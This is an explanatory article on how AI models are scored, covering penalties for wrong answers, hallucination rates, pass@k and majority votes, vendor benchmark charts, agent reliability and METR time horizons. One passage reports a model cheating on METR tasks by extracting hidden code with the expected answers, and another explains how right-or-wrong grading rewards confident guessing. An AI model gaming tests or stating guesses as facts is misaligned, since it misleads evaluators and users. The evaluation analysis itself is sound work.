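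*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines jumps within single training runs of Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training. The study covered sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump differed between seeds, and it came earlier on average in larger models.

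A probability can also make progress look abrupt, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is invisible on an ordinary plot. But the researchers also found a cause inside the model. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the relevant attention patterns formed at the same time as the jump. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version recovered most of the later performance. This is evidence of a real and fairly sudden change, though only in small models, on simple tasks and during training. It does not show that abilities appear suddenly as models get larger.

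Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of public leaderboard results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models. Scores did not jump sharply with model size on any of the twelve benchmarks, even though the metrics were not chosen to produce smooth curves. However, pooling thousands of models with different designs and training data would blur any jumps that occur at different sizes.

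*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. That seems right. As Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023, a jump under exact match is not, on its own, evidence of a sudden change in the model. But the broader conclusion that jumps in general come from the metric does not hold, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves said that they were not ruling out real emergent abilities.

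### Which metric for which question

Exact match suits a task like adding up invoices, because a total with one wrong digit is wrong. Per-token accuracy would be misleading here. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of tokens right gets only 82% of 20-token answers and 37% of 100-token answers completely right. If a person will correct the output, the number of errors is more useful because it better indicates how much work is left.

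Detecting early progress requires partial credit or a very large test. Suppose answers are five tokens long, and one model gets 25% of tokens right and another 35%. Their exact-match accuracies are about 0.1% and 0.5%, so on a test of 100 items both will most likely score zero. They make 3.75 and 3.25 token errors per answer on average, and 100 items are usually enough to detect that difference. Counting edits in characters is safer for comparisons between model families, because they split text into tokens differently.

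A forecaster also needs a measure relevant to the task, which loss on general text often is not. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's worked solution and measure how well it predicts each token. For example, they record whether the expert's token was among the model's five most probable. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the next token of a good solution, so this measure can detect progress while accuracy is still zero. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics.

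They tested these proxies in three ways:

- **Ranking models:** A combination of the proxies ranked 18 models on reasoning benchmarks that the researchers had not used to build it. The average rank correlation with the models' real scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. A single proxy managed only 0.54.
- **Choosing training data:** The researchers used tiny models to predict which of 25 collections of text would produce the best larger model. The best proxy got more than 85% of the pairwise comparisons right, with about 10,000 times less computing than benchmark accuracy needed for similar reliability.
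- **Predicting later scores:** From the early training of one model, OLMo-3-7B, they predicted its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, against 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from the amount of computing.

The last result comes from a single model and is less consistent than the averages suggest, since the proxies gave the most accurate prediction on only five of the ten benchmarks. No single proxy was best for every purpose. Patel and colleagues also did not try to predict accuracy on hard reasoning benchmarks, where scores can stay near zero the longest and forecasts would be most useful.

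Signals inside the model may give earlier warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses an earlier change inside the model to predict when individual training runs will develop induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern by copying what came next the last time. The method passed a blind test with criteria registered in advance. But according to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for early-warning signs is retrospective, because researchers identified the signs after training had finished and then looked for them in saved copies of the model.

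## Scores that separate wrong answers from abstentions

Plain accuracy gives no credit for either a wrong answer or an abstention, a response in which the model declines to answer or says that it doesn't know. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score.

### Charging for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

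p − k(1 − p)

Answering raises the expected score when p, the chance of being right, is greater than k/(k + 1), where k is the number of points deducted for a wrong answer. It lowers the expected score when p is smaller and makes no difference when the two are equal. The threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point, 80% when it loses 4 and 90% when it loses 9. The correction for guessing on four-option items deducts a third of a point, which puts the threshold at 25%, so a blind guess has the same expected score as abstaining.

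Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 55 right, gets 40 wrong, and abstains on 5. Model B gets 45 right, gets 15 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold for answering | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | 55 | 45 |
| 0.4 | 29% | 39 | 39 |
| 1 (right minus wrong) | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 75% | −65 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −305 | −90 |

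Model A gives 35 more answers than model B but gets only 10 more right. In effect, its extra answers are right 10/35, or 29%, of the time, so they raise its score only if the threshold is below that. The two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.4 points, and B leads at any higher penalty. At a penalty of 3 points, even B scores no higher than a program that never answers.

### SimpleQA and its F-score

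*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that names both the right person and a wrong one counts as incorrect, even if the wording is tentative.

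SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. It has the same form as the ordinary F1:

F = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

This gives 110/195 = 0.564 for model A and 90/160 = 0.563 for model B, so the F-score hardly distinguishes them.

The F-score also rewards some guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right. One more attempt, with probability p of being right, adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2p to the numerator, so it raises the expected F-score whenever p is greater than F/2. This threshold is about 28% for models A and B, close to the 29% at which they tie under a fixed penalty. It never exceeds 50% and is lower for weaker models. A model with an F-score of 0.10 raises its expected F-score with any guess that has more than a 5% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this kind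 of loophole and suggest a fixed penalty as an alternative, though they note that its size would be somewhat arbitrary.

Their results for four of the eight models they tested, in per cent, with the last column worked out from the others:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
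| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 9.2 | −13.6 |

GPT-4o leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 9.3 points on accuracy and 3.4 on the F-score, but trails it by 15.4 on right answers minus wrong answers. The comparison may be a little unfair to GPT-4o, because OpenAI kept only questions that at least one of its own models got wrong.

### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

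Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a fixed penalty for wrong answers in its knowledge benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The tested models can't search the web, and they are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than being wrong, so they should answer only if they are confident. The grading model can also mark an answer as partially correct, for example "25" where the reference answer is 24.8.

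The main metric is the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100:

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A wrong answer thus costs as much as a right one earns, which puts the threshold for answering at 50%. The benchmark also reports plain accuracy and a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

The denominator leaves out the questions that the model got right. The rate therefore measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. For models A and B, which have no partially correct answers, it is very different from two other figures that a reader might take it for:

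| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers / all questions | 40% | 15% |
| Wrong answers / attempted questions | 42% | 25% |
| Hallucination rate | 89% | 27% |

In the first results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%, and an accuracy of 16%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84% of questions, or about 22% of all questions. Leaving partially correct answers aside, about 58% of its answers were wrong. GPT-5 at its "high" setting had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so about 56% of its answers were wrong. When the two models gave an answer, they were almost equally likely to be wrong, although GPT-5's hallucination rate was about three times Haiku's.

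The rate can also rise when a model improves. If model B learned the answers to 10 questions on which it used to abstain, it would have 55 right answers, 15 wrong answers and 30 abstentions. The number of wrong answers would stay the same, but the hallucination rate would rise from 27% to 33%.

### Leaders under each metric

When the benchmark came out, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. According to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Grok 4 led on accuracy, so each of the three metrics had a different leader. The three metrics also had different leaders on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in April 2026 and at the start of November, after the company had moved to a new version. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, renames the index "Net Score".

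| Metric | November 2025 (version 1) | April 2026 (version 1) | November 2026 (version 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index or Net Score | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |
| Accuracy | Grok 4, 39% | GPT-5.5, 57% | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% | Grok 4.20, 17% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

The published figures explain most of the November 2026 differences. Claude Fable 5.1 had a Net Score of 46, third behind Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 (48). It got 68% of the questions right, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's Net Score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable got more questions right, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. It would lead Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. Gemini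 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but was not in the top three on Net Score, so it can't have got more than about 49% of the questions right.

Scores from version 1 and version 1.1 can't be compared directly because the questions differ. Version 1.1 leaves out "saturated" questions, which most models had come to answer correctly, so most models score lower on it. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20, for a score of 40. If the tester removes 20 questions that the model got right, its score on the other 80 falls to 25 and its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, although none of its answers has changed. Its hallucination rate stays at 50% because the tester removed only right answers. Artificial Analysis shows old and new scores for the same models and warns that the drop does not mean that they got worse. The 21-point difference between the Gemini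 models that led in April and November therefore doesn't measure progress, and it probably understates that progress if the removal lowered scores in general.

### Whether accuracy leaderboards encourage hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual metrics are one reason models still state plausible falsehoods. They say a model that learns from a large body of text will make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. In their view, later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers judge models mainly by benchmarks that grade answers as right or wrong.

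Under that kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and an abstention has none. If two models know the same facts, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will rank higher on average. Developers who aim for a high rank will therefore tend to produce models that guess. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

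"Why Language Models Hallucinate" surveys ten influential benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software repairs pass tests. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors, so "I don't know" may score lower than a hallucination.

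The sample of ten benchmarks is small, and Kalai and colleagues chose it from prominent leaderboards, which suits their argument because developers watch those. One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They point out that this doesn't solve the problem. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would score perfectly on that measure.

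Mathematically, guessing raises a model's expected accuracy, but that does not show that developers' models guess for this reason. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, which describes an earlier experiment with three open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and another with a penalty for wrong answers. They then scored both versions on two sets of factual questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. The version trained without the penalty scored lower in all six comparisons.

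However, a metric affects a model much more directly when it is used as a training reward than when it is used on a leaderboard. Developers also seem able to resist the pressure from leaderboards. Anthropic competes in the same market as other developers, yet its models had the three lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe is real, but it is still unknown how much of today's hallucination it explains.

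Their remedy is to change the scoring of established benchmarks instead of adding more tests of hallucination. Each prompt would state a confidence target t, tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and give the penalty for a wrong answer:

k = t / (1 − t)

This is the earlier threshold formula solved for k. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points (the paper mistakenly gives 2 for 0.75). With a target of 0, the score is ordinary accuracy. Ideally, a model would answer a question exactly when its chance of being right is above the target. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking the model for probabilities.

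### Who sets the penalty

The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title. Kalai and colleagues accept that no benchmark can match every use. They argue that the exact penalty matters less if the prompt states it, because one model could then adapt and do best at every penalty. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, a model can only use one level of caution, and the tester's choice of penalty determines which level scores highest.

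AA-Omniscience is somewhere in between, since it prompts models to be cautious but gives no confidence threshold. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will abstain on questions where it has a 60% chance of being right, and on each of these it will score 0.2 points less on average than if it had answered.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, show how a penalty for wrong answers can change the ranking of commercial products. They tested three systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions and a penalty of 4 points. They did not tell the systems about the penalty. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires all work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products.

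| Product | Accuracy | Abstained | Right when it answered | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 0.767 |

Google's product leads on accuracy and OpenAI's on the penalised score. OpenAI's product stays first at every penalty from 1 to 9, according to Do Rosario and colleagues, but this depends on their decision to penalise any answer, even a true one, to the 18 questions whose answers were not in the documents. Without that rule, Google's product would lead at a penalty of 1, by about 0.94 to 0.93, based on the published percentages.

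A penalty also increases the effect of grading errors. When a right answer is marked as wrong, the model loses 1 point under accuracy but 1 + k points under a penalty of k, or 10 points if the penalty is 9. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses with the help of an AI model and found 40 right answers that exact match had marked as wrong. They had not drawn the sample to be representative, so it doesn't give the overall error rate.

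If testers publish the shares of right, wrong and abstained responses, readers can choose their own penalty k for wrong answers and subtract k times the wrong share from the right share. This re-scoring doesn't show whether the model would answer differently if the prompt stated that penalty.

### Whether models follow a stated target

Kalai and colleagues left open whether existing models would adapt to a stated target. Terven and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B and found that it adapted badly without special training. They gave it targets of 65% and 85% on 2,000 trivia questions. On average it answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of those answers wrong, which scored lower than abstaining on everything would have. Training with penalties made the model much more cautious, but the target in the prompt still had little effect. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered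 by only about 2 percentage points, and the reduction was just as large in a control version trained with a penalty that didn't depend on the prompt.

A separate component worked better. It estimated whether each answer was right and withheld the doubtful ones. With it, the system answered 31% of the trivia questions and got 14.5% of those answers wrong. But on a second set of questions, the system still scored slightly below zero, and it would have scored exactly zero by always abstaining.

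He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found one reason such training can fail. The common method has the model generate several responses to a question, then reinforces those that score above the group's average. It also divides each response's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If half the responses are right and half are wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. The division has therefore removed the effect of the penalty's size, which was supposed to teach the model what the target means.

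He and colleagues removed the division and reduced the rewards at high targets so that very large penalties did not dominate training. They then tested a model with 4 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A model trained by the earlier method hardly changed its behaviour. This shows that a single model can learn to respond to a stated target, although its accuracy was still well short of the 90% target. Both research teams used fairly small open models, so little can be inferred from their results about how the leading commercial models would respond.

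### Whether over-cautious models gain

A model that abstains on every question has a hallucination rate of 0%, the best possible. Its AA-Omniscience index would be 0, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models in their first results. They consider such a model rare in practice, because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%. A score of 0 ranking well is also less of a problem now that the leading scores are around 50.

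High penalties on hard questions can still put a nearly useless model in first place. If a wrong answer on SimpleQA lost 9 points, all eight models that Wei and colleagues tested would score far below zero, and Claude 3 Sonnet would rank first despite getting only 5.7% of the questions right. Even at a penalty of 1, it beats GPT-4o, which got 38.2% right. Someone who wants answers would be unlikely to prefer Claude 3 Sonnet, so reports should give plain accuracy alongside a penalised score.

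However, abstaining more often doesn't always improve a score. In the comparison by Do Rosario and colleagues, the CustomGPT.ai product abstained most often and came last of the three, even at a penalty of 4 points. When it did answer, it was right about as often as the other two, so by abstaining it mostly gave up right answers.

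## One attempt, many attempts and majority votes

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A tester who runs each task several times has to decide what counts as solving it. The main options are:

| Metric | The model gets credit if | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt succeeds | A user who asks once and relies on the reply |
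| pass@k | At least one of k attempts succeeds | Someone who can check every attempt automatically, such as a programmer with a thorough set of tests |
| pass^k | All k attempts succeed | A service that has to handle the same request correctly every time |
| Majority vote (maj@k or cons@k) | The most common of k answers is correct | Questions with short answers that nobody can easily check |
| Best-of-k | The attempt that a selector picks is correct | A product that drafts several replies and shows one |

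A majority vote only works if answers can match exactly, as numbers and option letters can. Two correct programs rarely have the same text.

### Two models with the same pass@1

Suppose model A has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while model B always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 30%. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for that task

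pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The score is the average over all tasks. For model A, pass@8 is 1 − 0.7^8 = 94.2% and pass^8 is 0.3^8 = 0.007%. For model B, p is either 1 or 0 on each task, so extra attempts don't change its score.

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 30% |
| pass@8 | 94.2% | 30% |
| pass^8 | 0.007% | 30% |
| Majority of 8, if A's wrong answers all differ | 76.9% | 30% |
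| Majority of 8, if A's wrong answers are all the same | 12.6% | 30% |

A majority vote can raise or lower model A's score, depending on whether its wrong answers agree. If they all differ, two correct answers out of eight are enough to win the vote. If the model makes the same mistake whenever it fails, that mistake gets 5.6 of the eight votes on average and the correct answer gets 2.4. With 64 attempts, the score would be almost 100% if the wrong answers all differed and below 0.1% if they were all the same, because a large vote nearly always returns the model's most common answer.

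Real models fall between A and B. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's early Codex models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems that grades each program by running tests on it. On three of the problems, one model's chances of success in a single attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even the hardest of these has a pass@100 of 39%. Codex-S, a version with further training, solved 37.7% of all the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. With a 37.7% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them in 100 attempts.

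### Estimating pass@k

A tester doesn't know the true p and has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. Chen and colleagues made n attempts at each problem (200 in their case), counted the c attempts that passed the tests, and used this formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, so the fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no success, so pass@2 is 24/45 = 53.3%. By the same reasoning, pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), so pass^2 is 3/45 = 6.7%.

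Putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives a biased estimate. Suppose p is really 0.3 and the tester makes two attempts. The true pass@2 is 51%. The simpler formula gives 0% after no successes, 75% after one and 100% after two, which averages 40.5% when weighted by the probability of each outcome. The estimator with C(n, k) averages exactly 51%.

A larger n reduces noise. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the code model StarCoder's developers used 200 attempts per problem for open models but 20 for models available only through an online service. For a single problem with p = 0.3, the standard error of pass@1 is about 3 points with 200 attempts and 10 points with 20.

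The estimator also requires n to be the number of independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises setting n to the number of test cases for one program. A program that passes nine of ten tests would then have a "pass@2" of 100% despite being wrong, because every pair of tests includes at least one pass.

Testers who store all n attempts can re-score them under any of these metrics, but attempts sampled at one temperature may not suit every metric. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one Codex model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which raises the chance that at least one is right.

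### Picking one attempt

Best-of-k with a perfect selector scores the same as pass@k, since the selector finds a correct attempt whenever there is one. A real selector does worse. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among Codex-S's attempts:

| What the selector does | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Takes a single attempt | 37.7% |
| Takes the one of 100 with the highest average log-probability per token | 44.5% |
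| Takes one of 100 that passes the tests | 77.5% |

The log-probability selector scored 44.5%, closing only about a sixth of the gap between one attempt and the 77.5% achieved with perfect selection. Choosing by total log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random. A tool that completes code as a programmer types has no tests for code that doesn't exist yet, so 44.5% is a better guide to its usefulness than 77.5%.

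### Charts that mixed the metrics

When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it gave the model's MMLU score as 90.0%, next to 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini's score used 32 sampled chains of reasoning per question, while GPT-4 had answered each question once, after five solved examples. Google labelled the two methods, and its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gave scores for both models under each:

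| Model | Five examples, one answer | 32 chains of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points under the first method and trails by 2.7 under the second. The second column is a fair basis for Google's claim that Gemini was ahead, but the headline comparison used one score from each column.

The 32-chain method used the majority answer only if enough chains agreed, and otherwise used the answer that the model gave at temperature zero. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using practice questions. According to its report, a plain majority vote raised Gemini Ultra's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%, so most of the gain came from deciding when to use the vote. GPT-4's whole gain came from the plain vote.

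A similar dispute followed after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. The company's chart for AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, showed two Grok 3 models above o3-mini-high, the best OpenAI model then available. Data Phoenix (2025) reported that the Grok scores, 93.3% for the larger model and 90.8% for the smaller, were majority votes over 64 attempts. The score for o3-mini-high, 86.5%, came from single attempts. With single attempts, the larger Grok model scored 77.3%, about nine points below o3-mini-high.

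xAI disclosed the vote in its announcement, under the name "cons@64". OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out o3-mini-high's own 64-vote score. Growthyweb's *Did xAI Mislead People About Grok 3's Performance?* (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin defended the data as accurate. Babuschkin also accused OpenAI of publishing similarly misleading charts, though those compared OpenAI's own models with each other.

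Accurate data doesn't make the comparison fair, because the chart still compared 64 attempts with one. However, *Grok 3 Scales Up* notes that the smaller model, in its usual mode and without the vote, beat o3-mini-high on an earlier year's AIME and on two other benchmarks.
Making 64 attempts also costs roughly 64 times as much as making one.

### Base models and reinforcement learning

Training can raise a model's score on one of these metrics and lower it on another. Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check, using reinforcement learning to make successful attempts more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared such models with their base models, the versions before this training.

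The trained models had higher pass@1 scores, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. To see how this can happen, suppose training turns model A from the earlier example into a model that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The new model leads A with one attempt (60% to 30%) and with two (60% to 51%), but A leads from the third attempt on, when it reaches 65.7%.

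Yue and colleagues treat pass@k at large k as the limit of what a model can solve. They conclude that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models, and that training narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

That conclusion is harder to establish than the crossing itself, partly because a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a four-option question, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues tried to rule out luck by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and they found at least one sound solution for most of those problems. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result.

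The "boundary" also depends on k. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. At k = 256, the base model has only a 2.5% chance of success, so the trained model seems to have gained a new ability. At k = 100,000, the base model almost always succeeds, so training seems only to have made an existing ability easier to use.

A later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), accepts that common training methods often gain little at large k, but describes one that does better. The method uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the model's boundary, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then consolidates what it learned with reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. A loss at large k is therefore avoidable, but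 the new reasoning patterns came in with the teacher's guidance, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can produce them.

For someone who sends one request and uses the reply, the trained model is the better choice whoever is right. The base model's advantage matters to someone who can run hundreds of attempts and reliably check them.

### Agents that must succeed every time

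A shop that uses a model to handle refunds can't let it try eight times and keep the best result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for this kind of use. In the benchmark, a second language model plays a customer, and the tested model has to follow the company's rules and use its software. When the conversation ends, the harness compares the company's database with the correct final state. The benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

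GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, solved fewer than half of the tasks. On the retail tasks, its pass^8, the average chance that it would correctly serve all of eight customers making the same request, was below 25%.

The simulated customer also varies from one attempt to the next. This is realistic, but pass^k magnifies any fault in the simulation. If the simulated customer misstates its request in 2% of conversations, making them impossible to complete correctly, a perfect agent scores 98% on pass^1 but only 85% on pass^8. The same fault would have almost no effect on pass@8.

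τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, adds technical-support tasks for a telecom company. *MUA-RL* (2025), which uses both benchmarks, explains that the customer can also operate software in these tasks, so the agent no longer controls everything that happens. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) chose the original τ-bench partly because its long conversations let testers measure how consistent an agent is and how its errors accumulate.

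### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, must also choose how much reliability to demand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known metric, the 50% time horizon. This is the time a human expert needs to complete tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model may finish them much faster.

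METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR estimates how long each task takes people, mostly by paying skilled professionals to attempt it, and runs the model on each task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success P from the human time t:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which P is 0.5, and METR reads the 80% horizon from the same curve. At 50% the left side is 0 and at 80% it is log 4, or 1.39, so

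80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.39/β)

METR's estimates for three models from 2026 are:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Probably at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |

The same Mythos model can therefore be described as handling two days' work or three hours' work. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities were getting harder to measure.

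Claude Opus 4.6 has twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at 50% but a shorter one at 80%. This reversal may be an artifact of METR fitting a separate β for each model. If all models shared one β, the 80% horizon would be the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two rankings would have to agree. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compared the two versions on held-out results from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. The version with a shared β predicted better on 11 of 12 measures.

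They also found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks which take two minutes, so a small gain in ability can lengthen a model's horizon a lot within that range. They estimate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

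A model with an 80% success rate at a given task length may solve four fifths of the tasks every time and never solve the others, as model B would, rather than solve each task 80% of the time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon it put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With six attempts per task, that corresponds to a pass@6 of about 67% and a pass^6 of about 33%. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, the figures would have been 98% and 2%. Retrying a failed task would therefore have helped much less often than it would with even chances, but GPT-5 was also much more consistent on the tasks it could do.

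Many uses need more than 80% reliability. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. Those tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If mistakes made 2% of them impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Time horizons also depend on what METR counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

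The human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data support claims about the pace of progress better than claims about how long a task any one model can handle.

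## When two models' scores can be compared

Two models' scores are comparable if the difference between them comes from the models and not from how they were tested. Someone who reads that one model scored 88% on a benchmark and another 86% usually has no outputs to re-score. To judge whether the 88% model is better, the reader needs to know how both scores were produced, from the wording of the prompts to the final average.

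### Why the gap alone is not enough

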